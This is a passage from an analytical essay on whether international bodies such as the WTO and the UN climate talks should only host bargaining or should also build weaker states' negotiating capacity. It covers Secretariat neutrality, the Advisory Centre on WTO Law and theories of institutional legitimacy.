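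Weaker states that attend talks and prepare well can still have more to lose than stronger ones if the talks fail. CCSI's *Process & Power Imbalances Exposed*, a commentary from an investment-law centre at Columbia University, describes talks in Vienna in September 2025 on reforming the system in which foreign investors sue governments before arbitrators. States that had faced such claims wanted arbitrators to have the power to make investors deposit money in advance, so that a state that won could recover its legal costs. Stronger delegations wanted the same requirement to apply to states that brought counterclaims. According to CCSI, states pressing for reform were told that there would be no provision unless they compromised. This threat works because governments that like the current system lose nothing if the talks fail.

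The commentary openly favors the reformers, and a delegation from the other side would no doubt describe the events differently. But even by this account, the reformers won a concession, as the revised draft exempted states from the deposit except in exceptional circumstances. They had attended, understood the clause and argued over it, which an absent state could not have done.

The evidence that states participate unequally is strong, and there are good reasons to think this reduces small states' influence. But no study cited here shows that adding, say, five delegates would measurably change an agreement. States that care most about a subject probably send more people and also push harder in other ways, so comparing large and small delegations cannot isolate the effect of delegation size.

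### Should a body enlarge delegations or reduce the work?

The most direct remedy is to pay for travel. The UN climate body has a trust fund for this. Klöck and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that the fund paid for two delegates from each eligible developing country to attend a COP, and three from each of the least developed countries and small island states. Without it, many governments could not send anyone, especially to the interim sessions.

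The places the fund pays for fall far short of 15. Even if it quadrupled its support, countries with three places would have 12, and those with two would have eight. Klöck and her co-authors consider even that increase very unlikely. Liechtenstein and Iceland are too rich to qualify for the fund at all. Paying for travel also doesn't help when a slow ministry fails to send instructions. A government with that problem might gain more from two extra officials in the capital than from two extra seats at the summit.

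Small states can also make better use of the people they have. Klöck and Castro looked at whether they bring in outside experts, send experienced negotiators or keep the same team from year to year. They found signs of all three, mostly among developing countries, but no clear pattern. Some of the most experienced negotiators, who had attended almost every session since the talks began, belonged to delegations of only a handful of people. A team of two can lose most of that experience when one person retires. Outside advisers can provide missing legal or scientific expertise, but someone in the government still has to judge whether their advice serves the country.

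A body can instead reduce the number of people a state needs to take part. It could drop agenda items, merge overlapping ones, hold fewer sessions, or move some technical meetings online if poorer members have reliable connections. These changes don't require staff to help one member more than another, so even a body that only hosts bargaining could make them. They would benefit rich small states as well as poor ones.

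Choosing what to cut from the agenda is difficult. Every item is there because some government wanted it, and the strongest members are well placed to defend theirs. A shorter agenda may also leave fewer issues to trade against each other, and the chance to make such trades was one of the main attractions of a broad forum. Small states would gain most from cuts to duplicated work, but could lose badly if an item that only they care about were removed.

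Another option is to cap the size of delegations, which would shrink the large ones. One proposal would limit COPs to around 5,000 technical negotiators, compared with up to 100,000 participants of all kinds at recent summits. If places were divided equally among the roughly 200 parties, each would have about 25. Small delegations would be no larger, but the delegations they face would be smaller, and there would probably be fewer meetings because fewer people would be available to fill them. Klöck and colleagues doubt that governments would agree to a cap at present.

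A cap on delegation size achieves little if it covers only official representatives and a state can still bring many advisers. The UN Charter allows each state no more than five representatives in the General Assembly, yet *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, a study of delegations from 1993 to 2016, treats delegation size as a source of inequality there. Almost no limit would cover larger teams working by telephone from the capital.

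Many small states already share the work through coalitions. A group can pool its experts, take joint positions and divide up the meetings, so that a state with one diplomat has some idea of what happened in the other sixteen. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore convenes, has 108 members. IIP Vienna's *Beyond Great Powers* (2026) credits the forum and the official grouping of small island states with amplifying small countries' views on subjects such as climate change.

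Besides attention, small island states have won formal recognition as a group across the UN system, and small and vulnerable economies have won it at the WTO. Drawing on more than eighty interviews, *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion ‘from below’ in international organisations* (2019) argues that they did so by presenting their vulnerability skilfully. This fits Weiler's finding that vulnerable countries did better than their economic weight would suggest. But vulnerability will not help in every negotiation, because it probably carries much less moral weight when members are dividing up tariff cuts than when an island may disappear under the sea.

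Coalitions also have drawbacks. Members have to negotiate a common position before the main talks begin, and the result may be far from what any of them wanted. This takes resources and capacity, which some members have more of than others, and Klöck and colleagues note that the inequalities of the wider talks reappear inside the groups. A government with a single diplomat can leave much of the reading to its partners, but it still needs to know its own interests well enough to notice when the group has traded them away.

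## Does helping weaker members cost a body its neutrality?

A government with one diplomat in Geneva can turn for help to the WTO's own staff, who work in the same city and know the rules better than almost anyone. But they also serve the governments with which that diplomat is negotiating, and those governments may stop trusting them as hosts if they coach one side. The WTO is a good test case. It has run assistance programmes since 1995 while its members continued to call it "member-driven", but since 2025 some of them have openly accused its Secretariat of losing its neutrality.

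### Is teaching the rules a way of enforcing them?

WTO staff have traditionally seen their job as supporting negotiations, helping committees check whether members keep their commitments, and assisting in disputes. Training officials from poorer members is a different kind of work. In *Can WTO Technical Assistance and Capacity-Building Serve Developing Countries?* (2006), a longer version of his analysis that draws on interviews with 26 people, Shaffer argues that this training puts the staff in a dilemma.

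Suppose a WTO official visits a poor country to explain the agreement on intellectual property. She can present it as settled law, in which case her audience learns what it must do, but not how much leeway the text allows or whether the country should push to renegotiate it. Shaffer calls this a form of "soft" power, since nobody needs to bring a formal dispute against a government that already accepts the official view of its obligations. She could instead present the agreement as a bargain that members might have struck differently, explain what various governments think of it, and let her listeners judge it against their own interests.

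Which approach seems proper depends on whether one sees WTO rules as more like a constitution or a contract. An official who teaches a constitution is only doing what a civics teacher does, but one who teaches the terms of a contract is explaining one party's duties and leaving out the possibility of changing them. There were reasons to doubt that every rule deserved the respect given to a constitution. Michael Finger and Philip Schuler of the World Bank judged that spending money to implement rules in areas such as intellectual property and customs valuation would be unproductive for some 100 developing and transition economies. Jagdish Bhagwati, a prominent defender of free trade, thought intellectual property did not belong in the WTO at all.

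Staff also had to choose among the four aims of assistance that Shaffer distinguishes, and in 2001 they put freer trade first. In their strategy that year, they called trade liberalisation the WTO's core mandate and described their role as helping members understand its rules. An African representative told Shaffer that the programme was ideological: "They come to tell us what to think, what our positions should be."

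One Secretariat official replied that even a course confined to existing obligations prepares people to criticise them. That is true to a point, since people must know a rule before they can object to it. But an official at a development agency told Shaffer that the WTO discouraged its staff from advising countries on how to interpret an obligation in a way that suited their development, which a critical listener would want to know. Shaffer also suggests testing whether such missions treat members alike by imagining the same staff going to Washington or European capitals to teach officials what the rules required of them and why this was good for their countries. He writes that this would provoke angry arguments.

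### Who pays for the lessons?

By the end of 2005, governments had paid more than 71 million Swiss francs into the trust fund that the WTO set up for assistance after the Doha Round began. The regular budget had added about 24 million. Roughly three quarters of the money was therefore earmarked, meaning that donors gave it voluntarily for a purpose they chose. The regular budget comes from assessed contributions, which every member owes. A government can stop a voluntary payment much more easily than its dues. The donors also had a leading role on the committee that oversees the regular budget, so they had influence over both sources.

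A developing-country representative told Shaffer that donors had been careful to put the trust fund in the WTO because they could control it there. He said that when the subject was agriculture, the US Department of Agriculture would send an expert to tell countries what position to take in the negotiations.

Much of the help was nominally a response to requests from the recipients. Before the Cancún conference of trade ministers in 2003, members sent the Secretariat 1,048 priorities for assistance. The largest group concerned the "Singapore issues" (investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation), which were the European Union's main demands. Thandika Mkandawire, the director of a UN research institute on social development, compared this sort of dialogue between donor and recipient to one between a ventriloquist and a puppet.

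Many developing countries refused to negotiate on investment, competition or procurement, and the three subjects dropped out of the talks in July 2004. Trade facilitation stayed in, and later became an agreement that ties obligations to assistance. If donors had hoped to buy agreement with training, they mostly failed. Some countries may even have refused because they had studied the issues, although Shaffer notes that developing countries' new assertiveness could owe more to advisers outside the WTO. After Cancún, the EU warned that members would have to reassess their priorities for assistance, but the plan for 2006 still cost about 30 million francs, roughly the same as in 2003.

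Shaffer's evidence, much of it from anonymous conversations in Geneva in the summer of 2004, is enough to establish that donors tried to steer the help and that some recipients resented it. It is much harder to tell how often a government changed its position as a result. He adds that developing countries generally seemed grateful for the help.

Recipients tried to protect themselves by insisting that staff respond to requests and not decide what countries needed. India warned against anything "prescriptive", and Morocco thought the 2004 plan gave the staff too much discretion. But the weakest governments find it hardest to know what to ask for. Some told the Secretariat that they needed technical assistance to identify their technical assistance needs. A rule that staff may only answer requests protects these governments less than it protects India, which has plenty of officials who can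 write requests.

Donors' purposes may matter even more now. Britain has observed that trust funds for WTO assistance are growing in number while the money in them declines, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé*, Naidu's (2026) guide to members' reform proposals, written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Staff who manage many small funds, each with its own purpose, have less freedom to spend the money where recipients want it.

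### Why can't the staff act as a poor country's lawyers?

Shaffer thinks that courses in negotiation and in using the dispute system raise fewer tensions than help with implementation, because they serve the recipient's own objectives. This reflects the recipient's point of view, and a government that later faces a complaint from a former student may be less comfortable with the training. Once there is a case between two members, WTO law restricts what the staff can do.

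The restriction is in Article 27.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's rules for handling complaints between members. The article, reproduced in the WTO's *Advisory Role on Legal Issues*, requires the Secretariat to provide a qualified legal expert to any developing country that asks for one. The expert must help the country "in a manner ensuring the continued impartiality of the Secretariat".

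The offer is impartial because it is open to every developing country, but it still puts the Secretariat's neutrality at risk. An expert who drafted one country's complaint would be working against another member, which helps to pay her salary. Moore (2001), who was then running the organisation, described a more practical problem in *Inauguration Speech by the Director-General of the WTO*. Secretariat staff help panels, the small groups that hear disputes, to write their rulings. He said it was "inconceivable" for one part of the Secretariat to help a country litigate while another part helped the panel write the ruling on the same case.

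The expert can therefore explain the procedure and the relevant agreements, much as a court clerk can tell a tenant which form to fill in, but she cannot choose the country's arguments, play down its weak points or speak for it at the hearing. A government without trade lawyers probably needs that advocacy most.

### Legal aid from somebody else

The solution was to put the lawyers in a separate organisation, the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which opened on 5 October 2001 with its own treaty, members and staff. Claudia Orozco, a Colombian, came up with the idea and drafted the original proposal. Moore called it the first true legal aid centre in the international legal system, and said it could keep helping after his own staff had to stop, through the panel stage and any appeal. The Centre's lawyers do not assist the panels, so they can take a client's side.

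At the Centre's opening, its first director, Frieder Roessler, a former legal adviser to GATT and the WTO, said that an endowment of close to 20 million Swiss francs made it financially independent, while its members watched the budget closely. They had set fees low enough for poor countries to assert their rights but high enough to discourage waste. The least developed countries could use the Centre without joining it, and still had representatives on its governing bodies.

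An endowment gives donors less leverage than annual donations do, because a government that has already paid in cannot punish a lawsuit by withholding its next contribution. The endowment is also quite small. If the Centre spent only a 4 per cent return, 20 million francs would provide about 800,000 a year. The Centre was also less independent of donors for technical evidence than for legal help. Some disputes depend on scientific or economic evidence, and the fund meant to help pay for technical experts could not operate until donors pledged money. One member had already said that it might need such an expert.

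The Centre started with requests in four cases, a fifth on the way, and plans for a team of four lawyers including Roessler. He wanted to keep it small and hire outside firms when it had too much work or lacked the right specialist. Although the Centre's job was to take sides, two of its own members could seek help on opposite sides of the same case, and Roessler planned to send one of them to an outside firm if that happened.

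Members lodged some 240 complaints in the WTO's first six years, but only 11 developing countries had appeared as main parties before the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panel rulings. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, the Appellate Body's chairman, gave that figure at the opening. Private lawyers could already represent governments, so the obstacle was largely cost.

A later rise in complaints from poor countries would not by itself prove that the Centre had worked, because governments with a strong interest in a particular export market are more likely both to join the Centre and to sue. Cheap lawyers remove only one obstacle to suing. Somebody must also notice that a foreign barrier breaks the rules and gather the evidence, which exporters in large economies often do. Brazil's private sector helped finance its cases against American cotton and European sugar subsidies. Few of the poorest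 countries have industries that could do the same. The government must then be willing to sue a country whose market it may depend on, despite threats of the kind Snidal and colleagues report.

Legal help is also less useful when the court is not fully working. The WTO no longer has a functioning Appellate Body, and the United States objects to the way it used to operate. Every other submission that Naidu compares on the subject favours restoring a full system of panels and appeals. The group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states argues that the paralysis harms developing countries most, because they rely on the law to assert their rights.

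Other kinds of help could be separated in the same way. An advisory board to the WTO's Director-General recommended a "semi-independent agency" for technical assistance, under WTO management. Shaffer thinks the idea deserves serious consideration, but he notes that insiders would probably still have to join many of the agency's missions because they have the most recent knowledge. This need for insiders matters more for negotiations than for lawsuits. A legal centre learns by arguing cases, whereas an outside adviser may have no way of knowing what delegates said in a closed meeting yesterday. Anyone copying the Centre in another field, including frontier AI, would have to solve this problem.

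### What have members accused the Secretariat of?

The charge that WTO staff had abandoned their neutrality became prominent during talks on reforming the organisation. Kanth (2025), in *WTO Secretariat compromising its "neutrality" in reform push?*, reported that the United States, Paraguay and others raised it at a meeting on 24 September 2025. He wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and does not name his sources, but the United States and Paraguay have since made similar written complaints.

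In *On WTO Reform* (2025), the United States calls the Secretariat's role "fundamentally administrative, not substantive". It accuses the staff of trying to influence the agenda, pressing for particular outcomes in negotiations, judging whether members' measures restrict trade, and carrying out research that members had not authorised. A second American paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), suggests that staff could be required to report what share of their publications members had approved and how much the publications cost, and could be given guidance not to judge members' obligations publicly. Paraguay, in a paper quoted at length in Kanth's *Paraguay issues stark warning over WTO reform proposals* (2026), asks for institutional safeguards and a reformed budget so that members can control how the organisation uses their money.

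Neither government objects to helping weaker members. The United States says that in 2017 it proposed extra assistance for members, particularly the least developed, that struggle with notifications, the reports that governments must file on subsidies and other trade measures. It had good reason to want these reports, since 113 members, more than two thirds of the total, had still not filed that year's subsidy notification by the relevant committee's last meeting of 2025. Such assistance helps members comply with the rules, and the strong state in the worked example had most reason to pay for that kind of help. Paraguay welcomes changes that give members with few staff better access to information, and its draft decision on the reform talks would let the Secretariat provide technical support when members ask for it.

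Some poorer members also complain about neutrality, but they think the staff lean the other way. South Centre's *Mapping WTO Reform Submissions* (2026) lists African countries, the least developed countries, India, Paraguay and the United States among those demanding a neutral Secretariat and tighter limits on its support for negotiations that the full membership never authorised. India and the African countries oppose agreements among only some members, whereas the United States wants a way for willing members to conclude them within the WTO. The United States complains that the staff put the trading "system" ahead of members' interests. Officials who believed in more trade and more trade agreements could easily offend all these governments.

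An earlier South Centre note, *WTO Reform Framing Challenges in the Facilitator led Process* (2025), calls for neutrality and for equitable support for developing members in the same sentence. Its author evidently saw no conflict between the two, and many delegations in the reform talks seem to have agreed. According to a restricted document that Kanth quotes, many wanted the staff to do more technical work, including briefings and simulated negotiations.

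The United States has an interest in making this complaint. The 2026 paper argues that governments should be able to adjust their tariffs more easily, and a government that wants to raise tariffs will naturally dislike officials who publish judgements on them. It may still be true that members never asked for those judgements. But the complaint does not support the idea that assistance made the Secretariat less neutral, because the staff could have done everything on the American list without training any officials.

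The remedies could still hurt weaker members. If members had to approve each report by consensus, any one could block an analysis it disliked. The United States would still have its own economists, but the one-diplomat mission might have no others to consult. Guidance against interpreting obligations would do little harm to press releases, but if it extended to training courses, instructors could do little more than repeat the treaty's text. The United States also warns that the staff's conduct may affect members' budget contributions, so moving assistance into the regular budget would not fully protect that assistance from an unhappy donor.

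The WTO's founding agreement forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids members to try to influence them in their work. It also allows ministers to set the Director-General's powers and duties collectively, and the United States suggests using that provision. A rule that all members adopt is different from a hint from a large contributor. Britain would like an "empowered and agile" Secretariat that follows an agenda agreed by the members. In the papers that Naidu reviewed, no member formally defends giving the staff more autonomy than that.

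### Would a silent secretariat be neutral?

Advocates of capacity building reply that staff affect outcomes even when they help nobody. Moore's remark about panel reports supports them. When Secretariat staff help to draft a legal argument, a member with good trade lawyers can spot a weakness that a member without them may miss. If the staff stay silent, the member with the lawyers keeps its advantage.

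This is a fair point, but it does not justify every kind of help. A judge's clerk influences rulings without working for either party. Moore's remark also does not establish how often the staff change a result rather than write up what the panel has decided. If their influence is large, it is even more important that they do not advise one of the parties, and that somebody else does. The reply is therefore a better argument for the Advisory Centre than for a more active Secretariat.

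A form of help raises three separate questions about neutrality: whether it treats members equally, whether it affects them equally, and whether it takes a side between them in a live dispute or negotiation.

| Help from the staff | Same rule for every member? | Who gains most? | Takes a side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain summary of a draft text, sent to everyone | Yes | Members without specialists | No |
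| A negotiation course for members below a set income | Yes | Poorer members | No |
| A mission to help a country apply an unpopular rule | Yes, if any member in need can ask | The country, or the members that wanted the rule | It can |
| Private advice on how to answer another member's offer | Only if both sides can have it | The member advised | Yes |
| Drafting a complaint against another member | Only if both sides can have it | The complainant | Yes |

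Neutrality cannot require a body to affect all members equally, because even hosting affects them unequally, as the paperwork at the climate talks did for small delegations. Giving private advice or drafting a complaint would compromise the staff even if they offered both sides the same service, since they would be working for one member against another. Article 27.2 does not go that far. It is less clear whether a mission to apply an unpopular rule is neutral, and strong members are unlikely to call such missions biased, since they have the most reason to pay for them.

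The choice of who qualifies for help can also undermine equal treatment. The WTO lets any member declare itself a developing country, and as the United States points out, Singapore and South Korea kept that status even when they gave up lighter obligations in future negotiations. In 2019 the United States proposed denying those lighter obligations to members of the G20 or the OECD, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, and any member with at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade. The African Group replies that income and OECD membership do not capture structural weaknesses. Neither side's criteria are quite right for deciding who gets help with negotiating. The number of staff a government has in Geneva might be a better guide, because even a rich country such as Liechtenstein can have tiny delegations.

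Negotiations are harder to handle than lawsuits because they have no filing date after which the staff must step back. During the Doha Round, Colombia asked for training for its officials immediately before or after meetings of the negotiating groups. The staff could teach those officials how a tariff formula works, and offer the same class to anyone else who wanted it. But if an official asked whether her government should accept that morning's offer, the staff would have to send her to an adviser who was not also working for the government that had made it.

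## Which role makes an international body legitimate?

A body needs more than neutral staff to be legitimate. In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, the philosopher Christiano (2015) explains a body's right to make rules in terms of the duties it creates. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should go because they promised, whether or not the lunch is worthwhile. Similarly, members of a legitimate body have a duty to follow its decisions because the body made them, even when they think a decision is wrong. People who disagree about the two roles often disagree about where such duties come from.

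### Is the consent of states enough?

The usual argument for the forum role goes like this:

1. States have a duty to follow an international rule if they have consented to it.
2. A signature counts as consent unless it resulted from force or fraud.
3. A body can collect such signatures from all its members without changing their relative strength.
4. So a body that only hosts bargaining can be fully legitimate.

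The argument from consent largely fits international law. Consent is the main source of states' legal duties, with exceptions for long-standing custom and for a few norms that no treaty can override. The argument also does not require states to agree about justice, since each decides for itself whether a treaty is worth having.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject the premise that member governments' consent is enough to make an international body legitimate, although Keohane's earlier work supplies much of the case for hosting bargaining. They argue that many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, and that such governments have no legitimacy to pass on by signing an agreement.

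Counting only the consent of democratic governments helps, but it is not enough for legitimacy. A weak democracy would lose so much by staying out of the WTO that joining is hardly voluntary. Voters are also far removed from an international body's decisions, because they elect a government, the government joins the body, and officials there decide many questions that no voter considered.

Buchanan and Keohane argue against requiring universal consent as a way to protect weak states. They say it would give every tyranny a veto over a body's legitimacy, and that weak states generally have less to fear from strong ones inside institutions than outside them. In *Law Beyond the State*, Besson calls the argument that consent justifies the authority of international law "long discredited", but she thinks consent may still matter for democratic reasons.

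In the worked example, B had 10 before anyone proposed a deal. After A threatened to close its market, B signed a deal that left it with 4. Lawyers do not usually treat such a threat as force, so on the consent view B has a full duty to comply, which many people will find hard to accept.

### When is bargaining fair enough to create duties?

Christiano keeps state consent, because states are still by far the best means people have of holding anyone to account for international decisions. But he adds conditions. Governments must be highly representative of their people, and they must bargain fairly. His argument about fairness is roughly this:

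1. Consent creates duties because it gives each party a voice and lets it protect its interests.
2. It does this properly only if the parties bargain as equals, which takes more than an absence of force and fraud.
3. Very unequal economic and military power prevents states from bargaining as equals.
4. So agreements between very unequal states create weaker duties, and a body that rests on them has less legitimacy.

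He supports the second premise with the case of a drowning swimmer. A bystander who could easily save her demands a very high price, and she agrees. He has neither forced nor deceived her, but she has little duty to pay.

The bystander, however, already had a duty to help, so the comparison with trade works only if strong states also owe weaker ones something before the talks begin. Christiano thinks they do. In his view, all states must cooperate on a few urgent aims, including reducing severe poverty, which trade rules can help or hinder. Someone who thinks states owe foreigners nothing beyond leaving them alone can reject the comparison, and probably the conclusion too.

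Christiano asks that two people making a single exchange have equal access to the knowledge relevant to their interests and an equal opportunity to refuse or leave. The first condition corresponds roughly to negotiating capacity and the second to outside options. International bodies can do a good deal to make access to knowledge more equal. In the Uruguay Round, poorer countries did not realise how weak the agreements on farm subsidies were, but they might have with better advice.

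Advice would not have given developing countries another market to sell to. The United States and the European Community produced about half of the world's GDP in 1994, which made their threat to leave the old agreement so effective. According to Steinberg's summary of the results, quoted by Christiano, the United States received deeper concessions than it gave, while India, South Korea and Thailand gave much deeper concessions than they received. Several economic models even predicted that some developing countries would lose income, at least in the short run.

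Christiano concludes that information alone cannot make such bargaining fair. He thinks only strong coalitions of developing countries have partly offset the advantage of wealth, and in the Uruguay Round richer countries broke these up by offering individual members small side payments. His argument therefore counts against a body that only hosts bargaining, and also against one that offers courses and legal advice without changing outside options. But he treats unfairness as a matter of degree, so a body that reduces ignorance gains some legitimacy.

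He also identifies a problem with voluntary agreement itself. He thinks each party's power over a decision should be proportional to its stakes, meaning how much the decision can affect its legitimate interests. But in bargaining, the party with less at stake usually has more power because it has the better outside option. Karl Marx saw this between a worker who needs wages to live and an employer who can hire somebody else.

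The problem partly corrects itself between equals, since whoever cares less will usually spend less effort on the talks. But a rich country may care less about a trade agreement and still send far more experts. Christiano doubts that the international system can redistribute resources to fix this, and he admits he has not worked out decision rules for applying his principle.

Weak states also need expertise to meet another of Christiano's conditions. When a treaty serves one of the urgent aims, he thinks a state may refuse to join only if it can justify its refusal, for example by arguing that the treaty would not work or that its own share of the burden would be crushing or severely unfair. Other states may pressure a state that offers only irrational or selfish reasons. A government with a single diplomat might have an excellent reason to refuse but lack anyone who can explain it.

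### Judging a body by several standards

Buchanan and Keohane propose judging an international body's legitimacy by what they call the Complex Standard, rather than by the fairness of the original bargain. The standard includes the continuing consent of democratic states. It also requires the body to be minimally acceptable morally, which they take to mean that it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. The body should provide a comparative benefit, meaning that no feasible alternative would do significantly better without an excessively burdensome transition. It should also have institutional integrity, so that its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals.

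Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane add that it must release the information outsiders need to judge it and challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane treat minimal acceptability, benefit and integrity as strong presumptions rather than absolute requirements. A body's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them.

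A body that only hosts bargaining could be legitimate if it violates no basic rights, does its job better than the alternatives, publishes what it does and never promised to help anyone negotiate. The integrity test is harder for the WTO to meet. Buchanan and Keohane write that the WTO undermines its own legitimacy if it claims to spread the benefits of freer trade to all members but consistently develops policies that exclude the weaker ones. By the same reasoning, a body that promises capacity building and delivers little may be less legitimate than one that never offered it.

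They also warn against "duty dumping", assuming that an institution has a duty merely because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. Advocates of capacity building can easily make this mistake. The WTO's staff know the rules best, but that doesn't prove they owe poor members training. Christiano avoids the mistake by starting from the unfairness of the bargain, but he doesn't establish who should correct it. That could be a separate organisation, such as the Advisory Centre on WTO Law.

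The Complex Standard does not settle the common complaint that richer members unfairly dominate international bodies. Buchanan and Keohane accept that this could happen even in a body that respects human rights and benefits everyone. Because people disagree about what fairness requires, Buchanan and Keohane want the body to allow continuing, informed argument about it. But they say that published information is of little use unless people can get it without too much effort or expense, somebody has interpreted it, and it reaches those who need it. Weak members and their citizens may need help to take part in that argument, so capacity building could still matter under a standard that does not directly require it.

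### Equal influence or enough influence?

Tomlinson's theory of procedural justice, which Klöck and colleagues apply to the climate talks, starts from the political equality of the parties. Equality requires equal status, which covers respectful treatment as well as formal rights, and an equal opportunity to influence decisions. That opportunity depends on parties' actual abilities, such as forming opinions, making judgements and arguing for their positions. A forum alone can provide most of what equal status requires. But if some members cannot form or defend a position, equal opportunity requires somebody to increase their capacity.

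Klöck and her co-authors raise an objection to giving states equal influence. Brazil has roughly 400 times as many people as Malta, so each Maltese citizen would in effect count for as much as 400 Brazilians. Christiano agrees that this would treat people unequally. He thinks that, other things being equal, bargaining power should be proportional to population and wealth should not increase it.

He does not want simple majority rule, though. If the Chinese and the Vietnamese voted together on a treaty between their countries, each person would have an equal vote, but Vietnam could hardly govern itself. He therefore gives weight to population but also requires each state to consent.

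The objection is strong against equal influence but much weaker against help with negotiating capacity, since Malta has to read the same draft treaty as Brazil. Christiano suggests that it may make sense to equalise access to information between states, although a large population with more varied interests may need more of it. Population also doesn't justify the present distribution of power, because populous poor countries often have much less bargaining power than their populations would warrant.

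Klöck and colleagues respond with the sufficiency principle behind their 15-delegate threshold, which they suggest might apply only to decisions that may affect a state's autonomy. They choose this principle largely because it is more realistic, and leave open which principle would be better in an ideal world.

Under a sufficiency principle, the remaining gap is no longer objectionable once every state has enough, even if one delegation has 15 people and another has 800. That may be fine for understanding a text, because the size of the other side's team doesn't affect how well a delegate can read it. But bargaining is more competitive, and if one side doubles its team, the other may end up in a weaker position even though it is as capable as before. A body that has ensured sufficiency can reasonably say that its members were able to take part, but not that they bargained as equals.

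Someone also has to judge which decisions affect a state's autonomy, and a strong member could accept the principle but argue that hardly any decisions do. I think sufficiency is the more defensible goal for a body's own programmes, because staff can at least tell when they have done enough. But sufficiency does not satisfy Christiano's condition of fair bargaining.

### Input, throughput and output

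Political scientists often divide the sources of legitimacy by stage. In his work on the European Union, Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems for them. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process in between, including how open, accountable and inclusive it is. *Small States and the ‘Throughput’ Legitimacy of International Organisations* applies the three terms to member states instead of citizens.

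| Source | Forum role | Capacity-building role |
|---|---|---|
| Input: members have a say | Gives each member a seat and the right to speak | Helps members work out what to say |
| Throughput: the process is open and inclusive | Circulates drafts, keeps records and announces meetings | Helps members follow the drafts and meetings |
| Output: the results benefit members | Makes agreements easier to reach | Helps members carry them out |

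Both roles can therefore serve all three, but they can also conflict. The paper on small states describes a cycle in which international bodies gain input legitimacy by drawing in more members, then lose output legitimacy as decisions become harder to reach. Francis Gurry, who headed the World Intellectual Property Organization, spoke in 2013 of a balance "between process expense and efficiency". According to the paper, organisations try to escape the cycle by changing informal practices, and they involve small states in setting the agenda, choosing leaders, running the organisation and delivering services.

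The paper uses more than 300 interviews, including with representatives and senior officials at six organisations, to illustrate an idea, not to measure how much legitimacy this participation produces. It also describes organisations as using small states' participation strategically. A secretariat could invite small states onto a committee mainly because it looks good. Inviting them improves the process only if the committee sometimes changes its mind because of what they say.

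Helping weaker members negotiate more capably does not always slow an international body down, because an objection in the first week of talks is easier to deal with than non-compliance after signing.

### Who benefits when a government gets stronger?

Training a government to negotiate better may not help the people it rules, who live with the results. Christiano notes that the elites of a poor country do not feel the same desperation as its poorer citizens, which helps them hold out in negotiations. But it also means that they can accept terms that hurt the poor. A course for trade officials, for example, could help a ruling family protect its own export business.

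Christiano answers that states must be representative, but a body that helped only democracies would abandon many of the poorest people and would probably be accused of taking sides. A body that only hosts bargaining faces the same problem, since it gives undemocratic governments a seat and a vote. The risk of helping an undemocratic government also varies with the kind of help. Teaching a ministry's staff to test food for contamination can do good under most governments, whereas help with bargaining does good only if the government has good aims. Some support could go to independent researchers and campaigners, whom Buchanan and Keohane consider essential for holding international bodies to account, although a government that fears its critics may object.

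Help can also make weak members dependent on donors, as the WTO's critics feared. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, so more accountability of that kind could make its faults worse. Without help, however, weak states may come to depend on a powerful patron instead. Recipients should prefer the body's help only if it gives donors less control than the patron would have.

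The hardest objection for a reformer is that a perfectly fair body is useless if the strong states leave it. It would no longer provide much benefit, which counts against its legitimacy under the Complex Standard. Christiano also accepts more inequality than differences in stakes would justify, if it helps the international community make good decisions. But this justifies only as much inequality as is needed to keep the strong states from leaving. As the worked example suggested, they may complain about a better-prepared partner and still have good reason to stay.

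Strong states may even need weaker states as members. Daugirdas and Linos, in *Back to Basics*, describe this happening at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 countries launched it in 1989 as a temporary, selective club. By 2023 it had a permanent mandate, a secretariat of 65 people and 205 participating jurisdictions. Western powers widened it partly because the threat of losing access to American financial markets was not enough to make the rules work worldwide, and they needed support from absent states and endorsements from the UN. But participants still do not all have equal voting rights, and the case is evidence about wider membership more than about capacity building. Strong states may also feel less need for others where a few of them can solve the problem alone.

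### What do people think makes a body legitimate?

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment with nationally representative samples totalling about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They asked about the UN Security Council, the UN climate body and the IMF, and randomly assigned respondents to treatment and control groups to test whether particular qualities of a body caused people to view it as more or less legitimate.

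They distinguished procedure, or how a body works, from performance, or what it achieves. Either could be democratic, technocratic (effective and based on expertise) or fair, which gave six possible sources of perceived legitimacy. A body that monitors elections, for example, can have a democratic effect without being democratic itself.

Procedure and performance both affected people's views, as did all three qualities. The range of qualities that mattered was broadest for the IMF, narrower for the Security Council and narrowest for the climate body. The findings don't support the idea that only results count, or that only fair procedures do. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than an ordinary opinion poll, though people may respond differently to a real institution than to a description in a survey.

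Dellmuth and colleagues review earlier studies that reached different conclusions. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that people saw global environmental governance as more legitimate when it involved civil society. Tana Johnson found that people saw bodies as less legitimate when they gave major states special privileges, such as vetoes. Martin Edwards found that people's opinions of the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank depended mainly on what they thought each organisation did for their own country's economy.

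These findings give both sides some support, because the public cares about fair procedure, as advocates of capacity building would hope, but also about getting things done. Capacity building was not among the six qualities in the experiment, so the results do not show whether people would think better of a body that trained weaker members' negotiators. Taxpayers in donor countries and officials in recipient countries might well disagree about that.

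Even a perfect survey would measure only perceived legitimacy. Perceptions matter in practice, since Buchanan and Keohane think international bodies will thrive only if democratic publics view them as legitimate. But people can be wrong about how a body works, and the body may have encouraged the mistake. Lenz and Söderbaum (2023) study how international organisations deliberately try to enhance their own legitimacy. A publicity campaign could raise a body's scores without changing its rules. Even if nine out of ten people thought the Uruguay Round had been fair, poorer countries would still have signed it without realising how little it did about farm subsidies.

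## What happens when obligations come with help?

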